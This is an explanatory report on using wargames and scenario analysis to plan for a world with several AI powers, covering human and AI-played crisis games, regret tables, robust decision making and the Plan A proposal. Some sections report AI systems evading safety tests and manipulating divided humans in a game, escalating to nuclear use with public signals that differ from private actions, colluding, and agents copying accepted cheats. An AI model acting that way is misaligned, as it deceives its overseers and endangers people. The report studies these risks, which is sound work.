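Teams usually formed blocs along national lines. The Chinese government and its company often acted as one without being told to. American companies also sided with their government, but they demanded favours in return and hid more from it. Stealing model weights or research secrets was among the most common moves, and many players learned only near the end that a rival had copied their work.

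In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader, mostly with cyber weapons or conventional forces, though a few games involved nuclear weapons. Fearon's bargaining theory predicts this kind of preventive attack. Making the AI safer didn't remove the motive to attack. Strong safety efforts were frequently wasted because a lagging state started a war, fearing that the winner would impose its values permanently. The facilitators came to believe that an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments would be critical.

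Good outcomes almost always required coordination between rivals, but agreements were fragile. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with large research resources cheated. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and then signed a treaty with thorough verification. Even then, a die roll usually decided whether the AI was safe.

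No team in the 43 games delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Pauses before any team reached that level often led to better outcomes, however. These observations suggest that restraint is easier to agree on before teams are close to having the most advanced AI. A planner could test this by offering the same pause in the second turn of some games and the last turn of others.

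### What the rules contributed

Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and interpreted the results. They compared experiences throughout, so their three opinions aren't independent. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the games.

The rules also build in a race. They give each team conditions for winning, and the designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to show players that it could be fast. Actual progress turned out closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts. Planners can ask how far the rules encouraged each finding.

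| Finding | How the game may have encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Companies race | More research brings a team closer to winning |
| Governments react too late | The designers let companies pull ahead unless governments act early |
| Theft is common | Cyber power is a main resource, and teams can act in secret |
| Several teams finish together | Facilitators sometimes introduce a breakthrough that everyone can use |
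| The losing side attacks | It has nothing to save for after the last turn |
| Nobody delays deployment | The game is about to end, so waiting brings little benefit |

The last finding still has some value. Many players knew about the dangers of AI and spoke about them during the game, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences (many people in that movement work on AI risk). One might expect such players to delay more often than real executives. To find out how much the approaching end of the game affects players, a facilitator could keep the number of turns secret or roll a die after each turn to decide whether the game continues.

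Other findings depend on who was playing. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as more consistent than the American one and at least as careful about safety. But 21 of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, one in Asia and eight online, so this may mainly reflect what Western players believe about China. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing one party's president to playing the other's.

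The choice of teams also matters. In early versions, the designers added actors that had no advanced AI research and no authority over it. They found that these actors had little to do and rarely changed the outcome, which is a reason to keep the list of actors short. But the game was not meant to show what a middle power could achieve, and its designers admit that it handles start-ups and open-weight developers poorly. A European government would need a version in which it can use its leverage over chip-making.

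League and Dawson, wargame analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, identify a more general bias in games, which encourage players to act, whereas real leaders often wait. Players who have set aside an afternoon want something to happen, so even a well-designed game may make crises look more eventful than they would be.

For these reasons, games are better evidence of what could happen than of how often it would. If B's players find a way around an inspection agreement that engineers consider feasible, a single game has exposed a real weakness. But if seven groups out of ten go to war, the planner can't conclude that the real chance of war is 70%, because the result comes from only ten groups of players and one set of rules.

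### A cyberattack with no known culprit

RAND has used a much shorter format. Its Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence) exercises last two hours, require no preparation and put 10 to 16 people in the roles of senior American national security officials. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, that began in spring 2025.

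In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are still spreading around the world.

In all four runs, the players' decisions depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. Preparing for a clash with China would make that help very hard to get, so wrongly blaming China in the first turn could ruin the response in the second.

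The players therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included protecting military communications and critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, and a response plan written before the crisis. In every run they wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could do so selectively.

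RAND counted 50 participants across the four runs. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the fourth run. The organisers also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. Still, the same worry about attribution is more informative coming from four separate groups than from one.

The exercise's main limitation for planning around multipolar failures is that everyone sat on the same committee. Nobody played China, an AI company or the AI itself, so the exercise couldn't show how they would respond. The scenario includes similar attacks in other countries, so Beijing would face the same puzzle at the same time. Putting a Chinese committee in a second room would show whether each side's precautions looked to the other like preparations for war.

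### Two versions of a race to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, includes more of these interactions in its exercise. People play the leading companies, the United States, China, Europe and the AI safety community. Another player controls the AI systems and draws their goals at random from a set that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed ones, so the other players have to work out what those goals are.

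One player has described taking part in two versions. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and the humans won easily after it led an international pause. In the second, China had those qualities and everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

The difference came largely from bargaining power. When the United States proposed a pause, its alternative was to keep racing from a strong position, so China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed one, it had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and didn't fear losing control. China couldn't even win over Brazil, an economic partner that was afraid to oppose Washington. The game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, and China might have done better by pressing for a deal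 earlier.

The AIs gained influence by advising people and exploiting their disagreements. American companies missed the danger because their safety tests mainly checked for blatant misconduct, which this AI avoided. Later, conventional missiles destroyed many data centres, which made Taiwan more important because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of the world's remaining computing power.

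These accounts cover one game of each version. The AI's goals may also have differed between the games, which could explain much of the contrast. But the second game gives planners a reason to check whether the state that wants a treaty has anything the leader needs, in any scenario that includes one.

The exercise also shows how to represent a large population of AIs without hundreds of players. In the second game, the world contained thousands or millions of AI factions with different goals, but the five largest controlled roughly 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. One player could run those five and treat the rest as background.

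### AI models as players

Assembling a dozen experts is expensive, whereas AI models can play hundreds of games in a few hours and explain every move in writing. But the first large experiments with AI models raised doubts about how they behave.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The games began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each day, the models chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now long out of date. A policy brief by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI also cites a 2021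 study in which heavily automated wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

The experiment had no human players for comparison, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included 107 national security experts. It compared their decisions in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of players simulated by AI models. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed considerably with the details of the scenario.

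Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn had three stages:

1. The model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. Only that model was told about the change.

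The table shows how often each model crossed four thresholds. Each played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signals | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Reports of this study mention two different 95% figures. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, the figure in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). According to Panda and Reddie, at least one side also used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Two of those cases were accidents that pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the already extreme action it had chosen, and in the third,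 Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

In more than 650 choices, no model used any of the list's eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Payne suggests that training may have made giving in harder to learn than escalating, or that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

Deadlines changed the results. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. In one of them, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear strike on an opponent that had learned to expect restraint. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different stories, which may have contributed to the change.

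If a known last turn can drastically change an AI player's behaviour, it may also explain some of the late attacks by human players in Intelligence Rising. The deadline result suggests that a short test of an AI's behaviour in a crisis could be badly misleading if the test has no deadline.

### Whether the model or the game causes escalation

Panda and Reddie blame the text the models were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length but give much less space to ending a war or accepting defeat. States also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. Officials voice their doubts in private, so those doubts don't enter the training text.

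League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the games causes the escalation. They had AI models play two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first case, the players made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In the third, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

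Each case had only a few runs. Even if the models went to war half the time, three runs in a row would all be peaceful one time in eight. Unlike in Payne's setup, players in the first two cases set their own goals, and players in every case described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. Known results cover three of the four possible combinations of these two features.

| | Players describe their own moves | Players choose from a list |
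|---|---|---|
| Players set their own goals | League and Dawson's first two cases: no war | Not tested |
| The game sets a goal | League and Dawson's third case: nuclear use | Payne's games: frequent nuclear use |

The left-hand column suggests that a fixed goal can lead to nuclear use even without a list of moves, but it doesn't show whether a list alone would cause escalation. League and Dawson propose running all four combinations a few hundred times with one scenario and one unchanging model version. They prioritize this experiment because it is the cheapest of the studies they want and the escalation bias is the most important claim in the field.

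Even that experiment wouldn't fully settle the question. If the models used nuclear weapons only when the game gave them a goal, the cause could be the goal itself or the way the models pursue it. A human expert with the same instructions might look for another way to achieve the goal. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give people and models identical instructions, as Lamparth and colleagues did, and vary the goal for both.

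Running the same model more times doesn't remove its biases. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game world. The model seemed to be reproducing the historical record, which makes it a poor guide to an unprecedented crisis over AI.

The wording and language of a game could also affect how models play. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English, and tests whether cultural associations in other languages, such as Japanese, make models more restrained. Some models refused direct questions about nuclear choices but answered when the question was part of a game, so a model that seems safe in conversation may behave differently as a player.

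### Five ways an AI wargame can mislead

Many games use AI to decide the consequences of moves as well as to choose them. Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warn that the model's words then determine both what an actor attempts and what becomes real in the game. They name five faults, which could affect the European government's exercise in these ways:

- **Decision laundering.** Officials who already favour a policy present it as the finding of a neutral simulation.
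- **Adjudication opacity.** A model rules that B's sabotage fails, and nobody can check why.
- **Role collapse.** The models playing A, B and Europe drift towards the same voice and the same reasoning, so the game has several names but only one real player.
- **Escalation through adjudication.** The players choose limited moves, but the model that works out the consequences turns a minor incident into a war.
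- **Failure of strategic imagination.** The models repeat familiar moves and miss the unusual one that a determined opponent would try.

Role collapse is especially damaging in a multipolar exercise because it removes the differences between actors that the game is meant to explore. Using a different company's model for each actor may help, though models from different companies colluded about as often as identical ones in the simulated markets. The last fault undermines the main reason for playing, which is to find moves the author missed.

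Matlin and Riedl conclude that no wargame involving language models should inform policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that it is safe for that use, with evidence others can check. This standard is demanding, and human games have never had to meet it. League and Dawson argue that AI players should be judged against human players, who also have biases and can't replay a game hundreds of times under controlled conditions. Their point is a good reason to keep experimenting, but few experiments have compared AI and human players, so it doesn't yet justify relying on AI games.

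### Predicting people and testing AI advisers

Much of the disagreement disappears once a planner separates two uses of AI players: predicting what people would do in a crisis, and finding out how an AI system would behave if people asked it for advice or gave it authority.

The evidence that AI models playing wargames can predict how people would act is weak. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games between AI models as a study of human conflict, because wargames are meant for examining human judgement under pressure. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that could mirror human decision-making wouldn't capture how strange people are. No two states have fought a nuclear war, and no state has yet faced a rival with superintelligence, so researchers can't check the choices of human or AI players against real events.

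AI can still help run a human game. Panda and Reddie suggest using it to write scenario material, prepare answers to players' likely questions, help a team think through its opponent's options, and find patterns in the notes afterwards. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal, describes a platform on which language models play open-ended games or assist human players. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) examines whether an AI can act as a realistic opponent for people in a simulated NATO crisis in the Arctic. The European planner could have AI players run through Closing Window 200 times to collect unusual moves, then ask people which are feasible.

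The case for AI players is much stronger when the game is meant to study the AI. If governments are going to consult such systems, an experiment that puts the systems under pressure measures behavior that could affect real decisions. League and Dawson expect that future decisions may come from teams of people and AI, so they want to use wargames to study those teams as well. Matlin and Riedl also regard stress-testing AI advisers as the proper use of open-ended games today, although passing such a test wouldn't prove a system safe.

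The tests have to match the intended use. A result for one version of a model may not apply to the next, or to the same version with different instructions. A government that wanted to consult an AI in a crisis could run that exact system through Closing Window with and without a deadline, with and without a fixed goal, and in each language its officials use. With two languages, that makes eight combinations, and 50 runs of each would be 400 games. The government should also test what officials do with the advice, since a reckless recommendation causes no harm if everyone ignores it.

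On 3 December 2026, Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, released a benchmark that tests how leading models answer questions about nuclear policy. In *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI says that AI shouldn't make nuclear decisions and notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control. But a person can remain formally in control while relying heavily on an AI's advice. Because the benchmark asks separate questions, it also can't detect the kind of change Payne saw in GPT-5.2, which appeared only after many turns against an opponent.

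An AI adviser may also change how the other side behaves. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the National Security Institute at George Mason University describes a game it ran that year, in which a team playing China faced two American security councils, one run by people and one by AI. The China team backed down against the human council, but attacked two Taiwanese island groups in preparation for an invasion when it faced the AI council, which signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation.

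This was a single comparison, and Americans played China. The result still complicates the worry about aggressive AI, because here the AI's restraint seems to have encouraged the attack. Testing an adviser alone would miss this effect. The planner would need people to play the opposing side, and would have to tell only some of them that an AI was advising their opponent.

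## Testing interventions against the scenarios

Once a planner has written and played the scenarios, they can use them to test interventions. One way is to take a single proposal and write out, step by step, a future in which it works, which exposes gaps in the plan. Another is to score several proposals in every scenario and compare the results, which shows how much the client could lose by choosing the wrong one.

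### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's October 2025 essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a step-by-step method. A policy's proposer writes a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, and keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. If an actor is passing up an advantage, the proposer has to explain why.

In the most useful example, the project's writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman AI programmer. But both countries would look for ways to cheat, so a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which didn't exist. The writers therefore added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it, and they also changed their priorities for current policy.

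Other proposals run into different problems:

| Proposal | Question to ask | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many nations develop advanced AI democratically | Who decides what, in practice? | It only appeals to good values |
| Governments retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI | Could AI soon do the new jobs too? | It relies on a bad analogy with earlier automation |
| The United States beats China to advanced AI | What does it do with a one-year lead? | It stops before the hard part |
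| Developers pay for the harm their AI causes | Would that stop a developer whose rival is two months behind? | It misses the main danger |

Despite the result in the last row, liability could work well where the main danger is misuse and courts can still make developers pay. For a modest measure like this, the AI Futures Project suggests finding a scenario in which it makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how contrived the story had to be to reach it.

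If nobody can write a plausible scenario in which a plan solves the hard problems, that is a serious warning. Being able to write one is much weaker evidence that the plan would work. The essay compares asking for a scenario to asking construction firms for a blueprint, which helps weed out bad bids but doesn't decide who gets the contract. The plan also has to work in other scenarios.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own plan in this form, *AI 2040*. It recommends a deal called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. If the deal collapsed after several years, the world would have far more computing power, so a renewed race would be faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, guessed in an August interview with Lawfare, a legal affairs site, that ten times as much computing power would make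 AI research about three times as fast. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it roughly ten times as fast. To address this risk, Plan A calls for building new data centres so that the parties can destroy them if the deal fails.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret having almost nothing important happen inside the United States before the deal with China in the scenario. Serious domestic rules might be easier to pass and could make the deal more likely.

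The AI Futures Project says such scrutiny is rare because people may find uncomfortable problems in their own favourite policies, and scrutinising a rival's policies is a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. A planner working for a client has less excuse for skipping it, and could ask a colleague who dislikes the proposal to keep asking what happens next.

### When leaders ignore their country's interests

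One reader of the AI Futures Project's essay objected that the equilibrium question is useless for leaders who act on ego or whim, and cited Donald Trump's tariffs and inconsistent export controls as examples. The reader argued that if Xi Jinping mocked Trump's AI policy on television, American policy could change a great deal even though neither country's interests had changed.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* similarly objected that presidential candidates may never connect AI with China in the way the plan requires. Candidates might find it more popular to promise a government takeover of the AI companies, which the scenario doesn't include.

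Both readers are right that states often don't pursue the national interest. But a candidate who wins an election by promising a takeover is still following their own incentives. Treating the country as the only actor misses those incentives, and a planner can correct this by giving each leader aims such as winning votes or avoiding humiliation.

Whims are harder to plan for because nobody can predict them. According to the essay, scenarios can include actors who fail to serve their own interests through ignorance or poor coordination, but should state the reason. A planner can also test whether a plan would survive a whim, for instance by having one leader leave an agreement for no strategic reason and working out whether the others could maintain it.

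Plans that rely on threats are especially vulnerable to irrational behavior. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes a scenario in which countries hold back one another's AI through sabotage or the threat of it. Convergence Analysis points out that nuclear deterrence has the same weakness, since it works well enough only if the nuclear powers behave more or less rationally.

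### A table of regrets

Scenario scrutiny tests one plan at a time, but clients usually have to choose among several. Suppose the European government has enough money and diplomatic influence to support only one of three proposals: a verified pause in training stronger AI, rules and infrastructure for AI agents, or a merger of the leading developers into one project. The table gives the percent chance of avoiding catastrophe if each proposal goes ahead. The figures are invented.

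| Intervention | Tight race | Many AI holders | Automated economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified pause | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Rules and infrastructure for agents | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| One merged project | 75 | 20 | 40 |

The pause does better than the merger in all three scenarios, so the client can drop the merger without knowing how likely each scenario is. Choosing between the pause and the agent rules is harder, because each does better than the other in at least one scenario.

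*Regret* is how much worse an intervention does in a scenario than the best available intervention would have done there. The best scores are 80 in the tight race and 70 in the other two scenarios. Subtracting each score from the best one in its column gives the regrets:

| Intervention | Tight race | Many AI holders | Automated economy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified pause | 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
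| Rules and infrastructure for agents | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| One merged project | 5 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

The agent rules have the smallest worst-case regret, at 30 points, so a client with no idea which scenario is coming might choose them.

That choice is fragile, though. If the agent rules scored 35 in the tight race instead of 50, their largest regret would be 45 and the pause would win. Adding another option can also reverse the result. Suppose someone proposes a measure that scores 95 in the tight race and 10 in the other scenarios. Because 95 is now the best score in the race, the regret there rises to 15 for the pause and 45 for the agent rules. The pause's largest regret is still 40, so it now wins, even though neither proposal has changed. The table should therefore include only options that the client could actually choose.

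#### Which forecast to pay for

Minimising the worst regret gives an unlikely scenario as much weight as a likely one. A client willing to use probabilities can compare expected scores instead. Let *p* be the probability of the tight race, and suppose the other two scenarios are equally likely.

- The pause scores 80*p* + 40(1 − *p*), because 40 is the average of 30 and 50.
- The agent rules score 50*p* + 70(1 − *p*).

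The pause has the higher expected score only if *p*, the probability of the tight race, is above 50%. The client should therefore commission a forecast of whether it is. A forecast of when artificial general intelligence will arrive would help only if it changed this probability.

The threshold changes if the other two scenarios aren't equally likely. It is 57% if the only alternative to the race is a world of many AI holders, and 40% if the only alternative is an automated economy. An answer of 20% or 80% would therefore settle the matter, but an answer of 50% would make it worth paying for a second forecast, of how likely the other two scenarios are.

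#### Whether a proposal will go ahead

The scores assume that somebody carries out the proposal, which may be the least likely part. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Plan A puts the chance of its plan or something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. A table that used only the 15% figure would make Plan A look far more useful to a small country than it is.

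Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the tight race is 40% if nobody does anything new. A pause would raise it by 40 points, and agent rules by only 10. But European support might raise the chance of a pause by only 5 percentage points, which would add 0.05 × 40 = 2 points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the same effort raised the chance of good agent rules by 50 percentage points, it would add 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. Agent rules would be the better use of this client's effort, even in the scenario where a pause would help more. The US government, which could do much more to bring about a pause, might reach the opposite conclusion.

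#### A published comparison

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* makes a similar comparison without numerical scores. Its three strategies are cooperative development under national and international rules, a drive by the United States and its allies for a decisive lead, and a global moratorium. It compares them for different timelines and for different levels of difficulty in aligning AI:

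- Cooperative development does best when there is plenty of time, and also when alignment is easy and timelines aren't very short.
- Seeking a decisive lead becomes more attractive when alignment is fairly easy but AI will transform the economy within about five years.
- A moratorium is the only workable choice if alignment is very hard, unless timelines are long.

These are judgements, and they assume that someone starts out indifferent between the three strategies and considers all of them feasible. The comparison also doesn't vary the number of leading actors, so it can't show whether a moratorium that works with two would still work with twenty.

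Its most useful addition to the regret table is a check on which choices the client could later reverse. A government that begins with cooperative development can still switch to either of the other strategies. One that begins by racing for a decisive lead will find it much harder to return to cooperation, because its rivals will have started racing too. Moving from a moratorium to cooperative development may be feasible, but if chips have kept improving during the moratorium, AI could advance very quickly once it ends. Two interventions with equal scores can therefore differ greatly in value if the client expects to learn more later.

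### Robust decision making

With three scenarios and three proposals, a planner can work everything out by hand. *Robust decision making*, a method developed at RAND, extends the same idea to hundreds or thousands of futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

1. The people making the decision agree on their goals, their options and what they are uncertain about.
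2. Analysts use a computer model to run each plan under many different sets of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure.
4. The decision-makers weigh the costs of fixing those weaknesses, revise the plan and repeat the process.

The analysis starts from a plan and works backwards to what someone would need to believe to reject it, which can help people who disagree about the future. In the regret table, for example, there are 66 ways to divide 100% among the three scenarios in steps of ten points. The agent rules have the higher expected score in 47 of them and the pause in 18, with one tie. In all 18, the tight race has a probability of at least 50%. Two officials who disagree about the pause can see that their disagreement is about how likely the race is. The counts aren't probabilities, since nobody has shown that the 66 divisions are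 equally plausible.

In 2007, for example, RAND tested a Southern California water agency's 2005 plan, which had ignored climate change, in 200 cases. The plan missed its goal in nearly 120 of them, with total costs, including the cost of shortages, at least 20% above the original estimate. Costs rose this much only when three conditions occurred together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least a 3% drop in the share reaching underground reserves, and a larger climate effect on imported water than expected.

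RAND then changed the plan so that the agency would check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it grew too large. This cut the number of failures to about 30 without changing the plan's first steps. Recycling more water and storing more of the surplus from wet years cut failures further, to 25. Most of the improvement in the model therefore came from checking and adjusting, although a real agency might respond more slowly than a simulated one.

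A second case from Lempert and colleagues is closer to multipolar problems because the result depended on what another actor would do. In 2007 Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance and wanted to know if renewal would save taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the two most important were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured victims. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that a future Congress would pay these victims nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that it would save money at almost any other level of compensation.

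A planner can look for similar hidden assumptions about rivals. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes using robust decision making to test AI companies' safety policies. It finds that these policies control what a single company releases well but adapt poorly to the wider world. A company might follow its own policy and still be unprepared for a rival that releases a dangerous model first.

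The main difficulty in applying the method to AI is the lack of an agreed model. Water agencies can draw on decades of rainfall records, whereas models of AI races give conflicting answers to basic questions, such as whether more information makes a race safer. Running one of these models 10,000 times wouldn't show which answer is right, but a planner could run several models and look for interventions that do reasonably well in all of them.

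### Theories of victory

The regret table measures the chance of avoiding catastrophe, while a *theory of victory* explains how catastrophe is averted. Convergence Analysis divides a theory of victory into an endgame, which is a lasting state with negligible risk, and a strategy for getting there. The endgame should also leave people free to choose their future. The strategy has to be plausible and specify what people should do, so hoping for a lucky technical barrier doesn't qualify.

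The endgame has to last because small risks accumulate. Convergence Analysis notes that a 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century. If the risk started at 1% but fell by a tenth every year, the total would stay below 10% over any length of time. A five-year pause is therefore a theory of victory only if its supporters can explain what will be safer when it ends.

Convergence Analysis discusses three possible theories:

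- In an **indefinite moratorium**, states agree not to develop AI beyond a certain level.
- Under an **AI Leviathan**, one well-controlled AI system or AI-assisted agency has the power to keep everyone safe.
- With **defensive acceleration**, developers give priority to AI that protects people, so that defence stays ahead of attack.

Nuclear weapons inspired similar ideas. In 1945 Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, and Albert Einstein later argued for a world government. Russell's plan could work only until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb and ended the monopoly. Planners should check whether theories about AI have similar time limits. For example, a theory that depends on a single leader enforcing safety stops working when a second actor catches up.

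No single theory is likely to work in every scenario, so Convergence Analysis expects a robust theory to consist of conditional plans. In a tight race between a few developers, the client might work towards a moratorium. In a world with many AI holders, where a moratorium would be hard to enforce, the client might concentrate on defence.

A client that can't decide among theories can choose interventions that support several of them. For example, technology for verifying how others use their chips would help with a moratorium, and could also let outsiders inspect an AI Leviathan while it is being built. Merging the leading developers supports a Leviathan but leaves fewer independent companies to work on defence. If few interventions help more than one theory, committing to one may be better.

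*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence, whatever course its development takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. It suits a client that doubts anyone can choose an endgame yet, but it stops working once those options start to expire.

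### Signposts and adaptive plans

A *signpost* is an observable event or measurement that shows which scenario is becoming more likely. Adding a trigger, meaning a level at which the client will act, turns a one-time choice into an adaptive plan. For the European government, the plan might look like this:

- **Do now:** adopt rules for AI agents and fund research on verification.
- **Prepare:** draft an inspection agreement and train inspectors, so that a pause remains possible.
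- **Trigger:** put diplomatic effort into a pause once forecasters consider the tight race more than 50% likely and the verification technology has passed a field test.

Preparation can be cheap compared with what it protects. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first verification hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that research and policy today could make later agreements easier by reducing their costs and the security concerns they raise. It also finds that detailed regulation of AI in weapons and other mobile devices is less promising because the political obstacles are severe.

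The planner needs measurable signposts. Two of the readings below come from *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the plan.

| Signpost | Reading in 2026 | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| American lead over China | About six months (Kokotajlo, August) | A much longer lead could tempt China to attack; a shorter one would tighten the race |
| Lag of the best open-weight model | 93 days (Raschka, 3 December) | A lasting fall would point to many AI holders |
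| Time until verification technology is ready | One to two years (Astral Codex Ten, July) | Delays would make a verified pause less feasible |
| Existing AI chips that inspectors could trace | 98.5% (Astral Codex Ten, July) | A fall would make it easier to cheat on a pause |
| Agents that cheat after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% (Vaid, November) | A fall would make faults less likely to spread among agents |

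Both figures on verification come from people who want it to succeed. The 98.5% is the AI Futures Project's estimate. The other comes from Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, contributed some of Plan A's text and has recommended grants to organisations developing verification technology. Before relying on either figure, a government should ask engineers with no stake in the plan to check it.

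The 94% comes from programming tests, mostly with one company's model, so the tests need repeating with each new generation of models. None of the five signposts measures how far the economy has moved out of human control. The government could ask its statistics office to survey how many firms let AI sign contracts or move money without a person's approval.

The open-weight lag shows why a single reading is a poor trigger for action. The lag rose from 64 to 93 days in the month after Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so a government that planned to act whenever the lag was below 75 days would have started acting and then stopped within weeks. Averaging the lag over several releases would avoid this.

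China's estimated lag also depends on the measure used. Kimi is Chinese, so Raschka's measure puts China only about three months behind the best public models, half of Kokotajlo's estimate. Both could be right if American companies are keeping stronger models private. The planner should choose a measure in advance, or officials will be tempted to pick the one that supports what they already want to do.

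A trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. If it takes a year to train inspectors, a government that starts when the first developer automates its research will probably be too late. Flood planners set a warning level that is reached well before they must act. They can also wait years between reviews, as the Californian water agency did, but a plan for AI probably needs a review every few months and a named official with the authority to act on it.

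Rivals can change their behaviour in response to a trigger, a problem water agencies don't face when they monitor rainfall. A state that knows others will threaten sabotage once its lead reaches a year has a reason to hide its progress. Hiding it would make the signpost useless and could frighten the others into acting sooner. A trigger that rewards openness, such as a promise to share chips with any state that admits inspectors, works better when rivals know about it. If a trigger would give rivals a reason to hide what it measures, the client needs a signpost that is hard to conceal, such as the electricity use of large data centres.

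## Interventions for a world of several AI powers

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out the most detailed proposal for steering several AI powers away from disaster, an agreement between the United States and China called Plan A. Under other proposals, which need less cooperation, states could threaten to sabotage one another's projects, developers could slow down together, or governments could regulate the AI agents already in use.

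### Plan A

Plan A targets the race to superintelligence, and also the concentration of power that the AI Futures Project expects if one company wins. The scenario assumes that the American government acts wisely, while China cheats whenever cheating pays. It runs as follows:

1. In 2029 the two countries agree to declare their AI chips, and the whole world stops training new models for a time. Existing models keep running.
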